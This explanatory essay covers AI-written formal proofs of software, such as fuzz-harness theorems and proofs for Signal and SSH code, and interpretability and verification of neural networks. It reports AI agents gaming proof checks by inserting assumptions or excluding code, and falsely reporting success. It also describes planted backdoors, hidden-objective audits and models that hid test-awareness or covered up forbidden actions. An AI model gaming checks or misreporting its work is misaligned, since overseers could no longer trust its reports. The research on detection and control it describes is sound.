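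There may be nobody left who knows what an old business program is for. A web browser deals with so many people, pages and other programs that nobody can list everything it should do. AI could help people write down what they want, but they have to know what that is. People can still prove narrower properties of such software, such as that a browser never writes outside its memory.

Engineers can sometimes specify a program exactly without being able to say what its output should be. Donaldson is working on proofs for software that runs large language models. The numbers in a trained model define a mathematical function that calculates each next piece of text, and the software should compute that function. A proof could show that it does, but the text might still be false or harmful.

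## Can a program be proved safe when nobody has read the proof?

Yes, for any property that somebody has stated correctly, because a proof assistant checks every step. People still have to read the statement of the property. This matters more now that AI models write software proofs too long for anyone to read. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Reading those proofs at one line a second, day and night, would take nearly six years.

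### What the checker does

A proof can take years to find, but checking one that leaves nothing out is routine because each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. Similarly, it takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works without knowing how somebody found it.

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a small component called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) checks the proof. Everything else, including any language model, only proposes steps. If the kernel is correct, a bad proposal wastes time but can't get a false theorem accepted.

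Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem midpoint_at_least_low (low high : Nat) (h : low ≤ high) :
    low ≤ (low + high) / 2 := by
  omega
```

The first two lines are the statement that if `low` is at most `high`, then half their sum is at least `low`. The word `omega` stands in for the proof by starting an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, which builds a detailed argument for the kernel to check.

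The theorem is true even though it uses the same formula as the faulty `midpoint`, because `Nat` means whole numbers of unlimited size, which never wrap round. The statement would be false with `UInt32`, Lean's type for 32-bit numbers, because the formula gives 0 when both inputs are 2,147,483,648. A reader can safely skip the proof but still has to notice that the theorem uses `Nat`.

An unread proof is easiest to trust in mathematics, because the statement being proved can be very short. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles first presented a proof in 1993, and two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean version in 11 days. Nobody has to search it for gaps,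 because Lean would have rejected a proof that had any.

The theorem's statement and the proof's axioms still had to be checked. A comparison tool confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, so Claude had not proved an easier theorem under the same name. The proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. This matters because anyone could add Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Most programs have no equivalent of Mathlib's statement, because there is no agreed description of what they should do.

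### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Anthropic and Theorem found 123 libraries for which somebody had already written a kind of specification. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests libraries through harnesses, and every harness comes with the expectation that nothing will crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, the researchers converted these tests into formal specifications automatically, and Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq. The change is mainly in how many inputs the claim covers:

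fuzzing: the harness exits normally on x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

theorem: the harness exits normally on every x shorter than 64 MB

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. A program exits normally only if it avoids crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into the code), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

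The theorems are about compiled binaries, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Another advantage, according to Keles (2026) in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is that one processor model works for programs in C, Rust and other languages, because they all end up as machine instructions. Such a model is also presumably simpler than a model of a programming language.

Suppose a function copies a name from the input into a 64-byte buffer. To prove the copy safe, Claude must show that the name is never longer than 64 bytes when the program reaches that point. If an earlier check guarantees this limit, Claude can prove the limit as a lemma and continue. If no such check exists, the theorem is false, and an input with a 65-byte name will demonstrate the bug.

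A failed proof attempt doesn't always mean the program has a bug. The prover may need a stronger loop invariant or a missing precondition, or the automatic tools may be too weak. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) recalls how galling it was to discover, after hours of work by hand, that the goal was false.

In this study, failed goals often revealed real bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These bugs are good evidence that the theorems aren't trivial. They are also easier for outsiders to accept than the proofs, because a person can run a crashing input and see what happens.

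A typical binary had 18,000 instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. seL4's first proof had 24 to 27 lines per line of C. One line of C usually compiles to several instructions (the line in `midpoint` became two, plus a return), so Claude's proofs are probably at least twice as long as seL4's per line of C. They still prove much less, because they only rule out failures, while seL4's proof covers everything in its specification.

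But the ratio is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude worked with individual machine instructions, and the binaries contained C library code as well as the library under test. People also had to maintain the seL4 proof, which gave them a reason to keep it short. Langley suggests that with enough automation, keeping proofs short may matter much less.

The proofs cover only 239 entry points across the 123 libraries, about two per library. They don't cover functions that the harnesses never call. The theorems also assume a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor that few of these libraries' users have. A missing length check usually causes errors on every processor, so a proof for RISC-V is good evidence that the same source code is safe on other processors, but it doesn't prove that the binary on someone's laptop is safe.

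### Proofs about software that people run

According to Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, a C library. Leip's company, Zellic, and its partner V12 began work on x86 and glibc in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October they had a proof in Lean about complete runs of one small program.

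Even small programs are complicated under these conditions. Before a plain C program reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, it typically executes about ten times as many different instructions as it would on RISC-V with the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used. One of the routines involved, `strcmp`, compares two pieces of text. The simple version has 14 instructions and 4 jumps, while the version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is optimised for speed.

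Zellic's theorem assumes that exact processor, that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Under these assumptions, every run that reaches `main` must end in a specified way. The theorem allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, although it limits what the program may print before that happens. A program that always crashed at start-up could therefore satisfy the theorem, much as an always-idle kernel satisfies seL4's scheduling rule. An ordinary test run can show that the program doesn't always crash at start-up.

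Google DeepMind tried to prove stronger properties with AlphaProof Code. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report proofs about the 64-bit Arm machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. One property is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after such a theft. The team didn't modify libsignal's code to make the proofs easier.

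The proofs have about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of the processor's instructions. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, which are about 1/250 the length of the proofs but still more than twice the length of seL4. An error in some of them could make a theorem weaker than it looks.

### Correct proofs of faulty programs

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) shows how such errors happen. Philipp had AI agents write about 78,000 lines of security software, including encryption routines and network protocols. They wrote it in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada that suits automatic proof. The tool GNATprove divided the proof into 49,280 obligations, or facts to establish, and proved them all, but the software still contained serious defects.

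One was in the code for SSH connections. Both computers calculate encryption keys by hashing four items, including a shared secret K, a value H from the start of the connection, and a letter X that identifies the key. The agent swapped two of them:

- correct order: K, H, X, session number
- the agent's order: K, X, H, session number

The connection appeared to start normally, because the opening steps don't use these keys. The first encrypted message failed when the other computer ran OpenSSH, the usual implementation. Testing the agent's program against itself would have missed the error, because both copies would have calculated the same wrong keys and decrypted each other's messages.

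Another defect was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that has several sizes. The code packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. Published test values for the larger sizes exposed the defect.

Both defects are consistent with the proofs. GNATprove had shown that the SSH and FrodoKEM code was free of run-time errors, but nobody had specified the order of the items or the number of bits. Only some parts, including the hash functions, were proved to compute the right answer. The work is valuable mainly because it took little time. Philipp spent about six hours supervising FrodoKEM, whereas a junior developer needed about six weeks for comparable code and proofs, though this is a single rough comparison.

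A specification can also be incomplete in ways that are easy to overlook. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how a team at the organisation that develops Lean used AI to port zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean. The result, lean-zip, has a proof of this equation for every file x:

decompress(compress(x)) = x

The equation is what most users care about, but a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it. It doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that `compress` never produced, which are what an attacker would send. It also doesn't cover Lean's compiler and runtime (the supporting code that manages memory, for example), which the running program depends on. OpenNET also reports Claude's proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the published description of the format. Someone else wrote that description for another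 purpose, so the program and its specification are less likely to share a mistake.

Other work depends on translating the program into the proof assistant's language. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents rewrote functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, line by line in Lean. The theorems are about these Lean copies. To check that the copies matched, the researchers ran each one and the real function on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed the work. These are reasonable precautions, but testing can miss rare cases where the two differ, so the theorems may not hold for the real program. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, and the work had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

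*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists what this kind of proof still requires people to trust. The researchers trust the Rust compiler, two tools that translate Rust into Lean, and Lean's kernel. They don't need to trust the proofs or the intermediate statements that link one function to the next, because Lean checks how these fit together. The theorems don't cover secrets that leak through timing, so the developers test for these leaks.

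### When the prover cheats

Unlike a person, who usually wants a proof to be right, an AI agent may aim only to make it pass. When Philipp's agent could not prove some obligations, it inserted a command telling GNATprove to assume them, then reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade this. The agent later excluded many pieces of code from the proof instead. Philipp could not simply ban exclusions, because programmers legitimately need them for things like network connections.

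Researchers have responded by limiting what agents can change. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), people wrote the specifications and agents wrote only the proofs. Automatic checks rejected any submission that altered a specification or added an assumption. The agents had falsely reported success during the project, and the researchers concluded that rules work only if a machine enforces them. They add that their checks block only the tricks that someone anticipated.

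*OEIS Open* (2026), which tests whether language models can prove mathematical conjectures, treats each proof as a possible attack. The agent works on an isolated system, and only the text of its proof leaves. A clean system compiles this text, and a fresh copy of Lean's kernel rechecks every result and allows only the three standard axioms. The agent therefore cannot change the verdict by tampering with its own copy of Lean.

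None of this helps if Lean itself accepts invalid proofs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) announced a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have fixed it in the next one. The theorem is true, but a bug like this might also let someone pass off a false theorem as proved.

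A bug in a proof checker is easier to recover from than a mistake in a proof that people checked by eye. Anyone can rerun the old proofs through the corrected checker, and those that weren't written to exploit the bug should nearly always pass. But checker bugs are a greater danger with AI-written proofs, because an agent that tries thousands of ways to satisfy Lean may stumble on one without anyone noticing. Keles reports that people now routinely raise this possibility when a new Lean proof appears.

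### Has the difficulty moved to the specification?

Langley makes the optimists' case that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters. AI can therefore take over most of the work that made verification so expensive. ARIA, a British government research agency, is asking whether such methods could support a software repair effort as large as the one for the Y2K bug. It cites a benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which AI models produced verified code for 82% of tasks in one proof language but only 27% in another. Every task started from an existing specification.

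Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to getting the specifications, models and assumptions right. Their company sells help with these, but the escaped defects in Philipp's software support their argument. Keles adds a social reason for caution. People trusted the phrase "formally verified" partly because such work was slow and experts had examined its claims over many years. If AI has multiplied the amount of verified software a thousandfold, as Keles guesses, experts can't examine it all. Keles wants people to name the properties they proved instead of calling software verified.

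How serious this problem is depends on where the specification comes from:

| Work | Source of the specification | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | Existing fuzz tests, which software converted | 239 entry points exit normally |
| *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* | People, with agents unable to change it | Two libraries obey their specifications |
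| Chaudhuri and colleagues | An agent, with human guidance | Security properties of Signal |
| Philipp | Mostly an agent, with human review | No run-time errors, and correct results for some parts |

Specifying crash-freedom takes almost no invention, because nobody wants a library to crash. People can quickly extend such proofs to more code, including old code whose purpose they have forgotten. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes how AI agents completed 22 proofs that parts of the C code in xz's compression library use memory safely. The work took 70 days and 1,595 sessions, and people kept control of the specifications. The library was the target of the 2024 backdoor, but the proofs would not have exposed it because it was not in that C code.

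Specifications of what a program should do are harder to review, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Philipp's SSH specification lacked a requirement about the order of four items, and a careful reader could have missed the gap because everything the specification did say was correct. Someone who suspects such a gap can test for it by putting a known bug into the program and running the proof again. If the proof still passes, the specification doesn't cover that bug.

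## How much of this carries over to neural networks?

Each of these methods has a counterpart for neural networks, but the results are firm only for small networks or narrow questions. Researchers have explained how one small network adds numbers, proved a minimum accuracy for another, and found behaviour that colleagues had hidden in a language model. Nobody has fully explained a language model or proved that one is safe.

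### Weights, activations and features

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, and in many networks replaces a negative total with zero. Its output for a given input is called its activation. People choose the architecture, meaning the number of neurons and how they connect, but an automatic process called training sets the weights. Training runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to improve the answers.

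One neuron can compute the same thing as `midpoint`, apart from the rounding. If both weights are 0.5, the inputs 4 and 10 give 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. Training might instead stop at weights of 0.499 and 0.502, which give 7.016. This neuron nearly computes an average, but we can't say whether 7.016 is a bug until we decide how accurate the answer has to be.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a picture contains a car. It may correspond to one neuron or to a pattern across many. Olah admits the term is surprisingly hard to define. For example, defining it as any function of the input would be too broad, because "car or cat" would count as much as "car".

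### Olah's comparison

Olah compares more than the weights with a compiled program:

| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor that runs it | Architecture |
| Contents of memory during a run | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature |

Olah thinks the last row matters most. A line such as `y = x + 5` means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what `x` and `y` stand for. Likewise, nobody can interpret a weight without knowing what the two neurons it connects stand for. A reverse engineer with a stripped binary has to work out which parts of memory form a variable, then what each variable holds. The layout usually helps, because processors handle memory in whole bytes and programmers seldom pack eight unrelated facts into one byte. Similarly, the step in a network that turns negative values into zero acts on each neuron separately, which makes training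 more likely to give each neuron its own feature.

Other researchers expected modularity to be the key to understanding networks, as it often is for programs. Olah replies that a program written as one giant function might be hard to read, but one whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be terrifying.

### Advice from a reverse engineer

In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, who studies neural networks, recounts a conversation with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering. Nanda had imagined that reverse engineers try to recover the complete source code. Yona said this is rarely the goal and would waste a lot of time. He starts with educated guesses, runs the program on many inputs, and reads only the code he needs to choose between the guesses.

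Most of the work is therefore finding the right place to read. Suppose a program shows an error window when someone enters a wrong serial number. To find the code that checks the number, a reverse engineer can pause the program at every instruction that opens a window, see which one runs, and trace back to the code that called it. Unusual patterns also help. If code that handles images does a lot of multiplication with fractional numbers, it is probably decompressing them.

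Nanda based a plan for neural networks on this. Researchers would train a small network on one task that a large network also performs, work out how the small one does it, and then search the large one for the same pattern. A match would be evidence, though not rigorous, of how the large network does the task.

Yona's shortcuts may not work as well on networks yet. Expert reverse engineers can skim because they learned the details first, and because decompilers do much of the tedious work before anyone starts reading. Nanda thought interpretability researchers were still at the stage of learning from details. Yona also pointed out that programs usually represent their inputs in standard ways, so a reverse engineer knows what an image looks like in memory, whereas finding out how a network represents anything takes a lot of effort. Most networks also can't call one routine from many places,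 as a program can, so they may have to learn the same computation several times in different layers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Yona advises reverse engineers to think like the programmer who wrote the code. Nobody wrote a trained network's weights, so there is no programmer's intention to guess and no source code to recover. Nobody divided the network into modules with interfaces either. Its training examples show what it should do in particular cases, but they rarely amount to a specification.

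A network's variables can also be harder to separate than a program's. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's two numbers, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. When only A is present, the total is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the readings for B and C become zero. When A and B are both present, the total for each is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well if features rarely occur together, but neither neuron stands for any one feature. Researchers call this superposition, and many responded by training a second network to separate the features and studying its output instead of the original neurons.

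In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most of this untangling was unnecessary. In 2019, he and Olah had found the first supposed example of superposition, in an image classifier that seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons. He also found that with a better architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the classifier's last layer were easy to interpret.

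Cammarata also estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on how strongly a neuron must respond before it counts, and on what counts as one job.

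*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short descriptions could predict when neurons would respond, and concluded that they mostly could. One example is a neuron for Colorado that is occasionally also used for tornadoes. Tigges and Kowal work with Cammarata at the company Goodfire, but Shone and Dunlap, in a programme run by Anthropic, reached a partly similar view. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, although a network spreads each fact across many neurons.

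Critics were less impressed, according to a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton and Cammarata can both be right, because a program can have a good name for every variable while nobody knows how it reaches its results. If Cammarata is right, reverse engineers of networks have recovered something like the variable names that compilation strips out. That would be a large advance, but they would still have to work out how the network uses those variables.

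### Checking an explanation

Hobbyists who rebuild a game can check their work by comparing its bytes with the original's. Explanations of neural networks are approximate, so they can't be tested this way. Researchers instead use ablation: they replace the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out, for instance with zeros or average values, and measure how much the behaviour changes.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used this method to explain how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one word to another. They found 26 heads that detect the repeated name and suppress it, which leaves "Mary". With only these heads working normally, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one was still 87% as large as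 usual.

It is unclear how good 87% is. Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed in 2024 that such scores can change a lot with the details of the ablation, such as whether researchers replace whole heads or single connections.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a test closer to recompiling. One language model describes a set of activations in words, and a second model tries to reproduce the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both models for a close reproduction. A close match shows that the description contains the right information, but the method doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and in principle the two models could come to use words with meanings only they share. The researchers therefore confirmed important findings by other methods.

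In other respects networks are easier to study than programs. Researchers who have the weights can record every activation, change any of them, and run the network again on the same input. Hutchins learned what WannaCry's domain did by running the program with and without access to the domain, and researchers can run the same kind of experiment on any neuron. They can also calculate, for all the weights at once, how much a small change to each would affect the answer, whereas changing one bit of a program may do nothing or make it crash.

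### How much have researchers explained?

In 2023, Nanda and four colleagues worked out how a small neural network adds whole numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 when the sum reaches 113, so 60 + 70 = 17. Theirs is one of the most complete explanations of a neural network. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and has roughly 227,000 weights.

The network treats each number as a position on a circle with 113 marks. Going 60 marks round and then another 70 takes you to mark 17. To do this with multiplication and addition, the network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle, wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines two inputs with the school formula

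cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching formula for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

With a single value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer off by one scores only 0.71, but an answer off by eight scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is almost a full turn of 113. The network adds up the scores for five values of k, and a wrong answer may score well for one of them but not for all five.

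Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights and activations, and removing the five frequencies destroyed the network's accuracy. They showed that the neurons multiplied the waves, but not how. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the neurons do this by together approximating an integral. The explanation also doesn't apply to every network that learns this task. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that a slightly different architecture can lead to a different method, which begins by averaging the two positions on the circle.

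A computer can check the network's sums for all 12,769 pairs of inputs in moments, so nobody needed the explanation for that. The network was useful because researchers could check their understanding of it so thoroughly.

Researchers can also get a reliable check by starting with a program and turning it into a network. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published Tracr, a compiler that translates short programs, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. Any explanation of the resulting network can be checked against the program. In 2024, Hannes Thurnherr and Kaspar Riesen trained a model to decompile such networks. It recovered more than 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of the programs it produced behaved like the originals. Tracr's weights are much tidier than trained ones, so this shows that decompilation can work when a network has a source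 program, but not that a trained language model has a readable equivalent.

For larger models, researchers have explained only how particular answers are produced. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the size of the sum, another computes that its last digit is 5, and together they give 95. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also replaces many of the model's neurons with a larger set of more readable features, so each explanation partly describes these replacements rather than the original model.

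### What can researchers prove about a network?

An explanation can also shorten a proof. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Attention rises by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number goes up by one. If the input is 12, 30, 47, 50, the network gives about 98% of its attention to 50. If the input is 49, 49, 49, 50, it gives only about 53% to 50, so such inputs are harder. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues set to zero the part of the attention that depends on position, accuracy was 99.93%.

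The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, or nearly 17 million. A shorter proof uses the explanation to avoid most of that work. The second proof below considers only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assumes that they come in the worst order. The third also relies on the account of how attention and copying work, so it doesn't check every combination of three numbers.

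| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's structure and ignore order | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one method of tightening the estimate | About 2 million | 34.9% |

All four proofs are about the same networks, which are almost always right. The guarantees get weaker because each explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points and 100 irregularities can each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are random, they will usually change the lead by about 1, which is too little to change the answer. In the worst case they all subtract, reducing the lead by 10, so the proof fails.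 Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks, because the worst-case error can grow quickly as it passes from one component to the next.

Researchers can use the same trade-off to compare explanations. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network. More accurate explanations also gave stronger guarantees, while an explanation that only sounds right doesn't help a proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have since extended the method to modular addition and similar tasks. People still write these proofs by hand, which makes the method hard to apply to larger models, though the proof-writing AI systems that handled software libraries might eventually help.

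Other verifiers need no explanation of the network. They usually prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. For a picture x, the property is:

for every picture x′ whose pixels all differ from those of x by at most ε, the network gives x′ the same label as x

Many of these tools calculate a range for each neuron, as Astrée does for each variable, and so don't record how values depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but an analyser that keeps only the ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. Better tools keep some of the relationships, or split the problem into cases.

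Networks that replace an existing program can have a specification. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues examined 45 networks for a system that warns unmanned aircraft about collisions. Each had 300 neurons, and together they replaced a table of more than two gigabytes. The researchers proved, for example, that some of the networks would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

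Robustness verifiers have become much faster since then. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, can handle networks with millions of weights. The competition has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though only for very small changes to the picture. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer, scales further. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues used it to guarantee that a classifier of everyday pictures was right on 49% of test images despite limited tampering. The guarantee is statistical, so it has a small chance of being wrong.

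Robustness is a weak specification, since a classifier that labelled every picture "cat" would be perfectly robust. Each proof also usually covers only small changes to one picture, so a new picture needs a new proof. For language models, even defining a small change is hard, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request.

### Can anyone find a hidden function?

An attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor in a network, for example by teaching it to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears. The weights contain no suspicious line for a reader to notice, and neither did the compressed test files that hid the backdoor in xz.

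In a 2023 contest, organisers trained language models to respond to secret phrases with particular harmful sentences. They gave contestants the sentences and asked them to find the phrases. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the planted phrases, no better than a simple method that sampled similar text at random. Contestants could find other phrases that produced the same sentences much more easily. A search can therefore show that a model can do something harmful without revealing how the attacker intended to trigger it.

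A 2024 contest used five models with different secret phrases but otherwise similar training. Some of the leading teams searched for the phrases by comparing the models' weights for each word, because the weights differed most for words in the phrases. Defenders of ordinary software have had similar success comparing a suspect file with another copy, but the owner of a single network may have nothing to compare it with.

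Shone and Dunlap make such a comparison between each neuron in a further-trained language model and the same neuron in the original model, to find the ones behind a planted backdoor or other hidden behaviour. This helped an auditor identify what the models had learned. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of them seemed to hide the knowledge instead, with mechanisms like those of a backdoor.

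In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could uncover a model's hidden objective. One team trained the model to do whatever it believed the system scoring its answers would reward, including odd habits such as putting chocolate in unsuitable recipes. Four other teams, which weren't told the objective, had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three succeeded, using the model's weights, its training data or both. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

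This was a fair test of whether people can find a hidden objective, but the auditors knew to look for something. Reviewers of ordinary code also do much better when told to look for a vulnerability. The auditors were also helped by documents in the training data that described the odd habits, and a real investigator may not have such documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that AI agents that could read activations as text did better than other agents on a similar exercise, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, reading activations as text also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this.

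No method can find every backdoor in a neural network if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir described two ways to plant a backdoor that defenders cannot detect. One adds a check for a digital signature to the network. An attacker with the secret key can sign any input by changing it slightly, and the network then gives the answer the attacker wants. Someone who can only query the network can't find an input on which it differs from the clean version, because that would require forging a signature. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the added check.

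The second method hides the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data. Some training methods begin by drawing random weights and never change them. The attacker draws these weights from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is practically impossible. The attacker, who knows the pattern, can use it to change the network's answers.

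The second result rules out a general method that would certify any network as free of backdoors by inspecting its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for simple kinds of network, and it doesn't show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. Defenders may need another method, and in this case customers could supply the random numbers themselves and rerun the training to check the result, as people do with reproducible builds. This would be very expensive for a large language model, and it would not help if the training data contained the backdoor.

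### Should researchers aim for a complete explanation?

By Olah's comparison, researchers might one day understand a whole network, as people eventually understand large programs. He expected this to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, with no standard procedure and no short answer. Cammarata is more hopeful than most of the field has been. If neurons are already readable, AI agents can study huge numbers of neurons and their connections without untangling the neurons first.

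Two leading research groups have moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and that they would judge their progress by experiment. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

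One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss what matters. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what a model was responding to when it did so, and they can often find this out without explaining the rest of the network. Lindsey also reports that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to use it for monitoring. It is not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

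This is how malware analysts work, and it suits questions like theirs about why something happened. An analyst who wants to know why a model attacked a server can stop after finding the cause. Confirming that a model contains no hidden objective would require examining every part of it, because the objective could be in any part left unexamined. A complete explanation would help, although the work of Goldwasser and colleagues suggests that even a very careful one could miss a function that someone had hidden with cryptography.

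Some researchers in formal verification would rather prove that an AI system is safe than explain how its network works. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the verification researcher Sanjit Seshia, proposed that developers combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification. The proof could cover each plan or program the network produces instead of the network itself, and a checker would reject any output without a valid proof. This is already practical when an AI writes a compression library, because people can state what the library must do. It is much harder when an AI gives medical advice or runs a company, because the proof would rely on a model of how people and economies behave, and no existing model is accurate enough.
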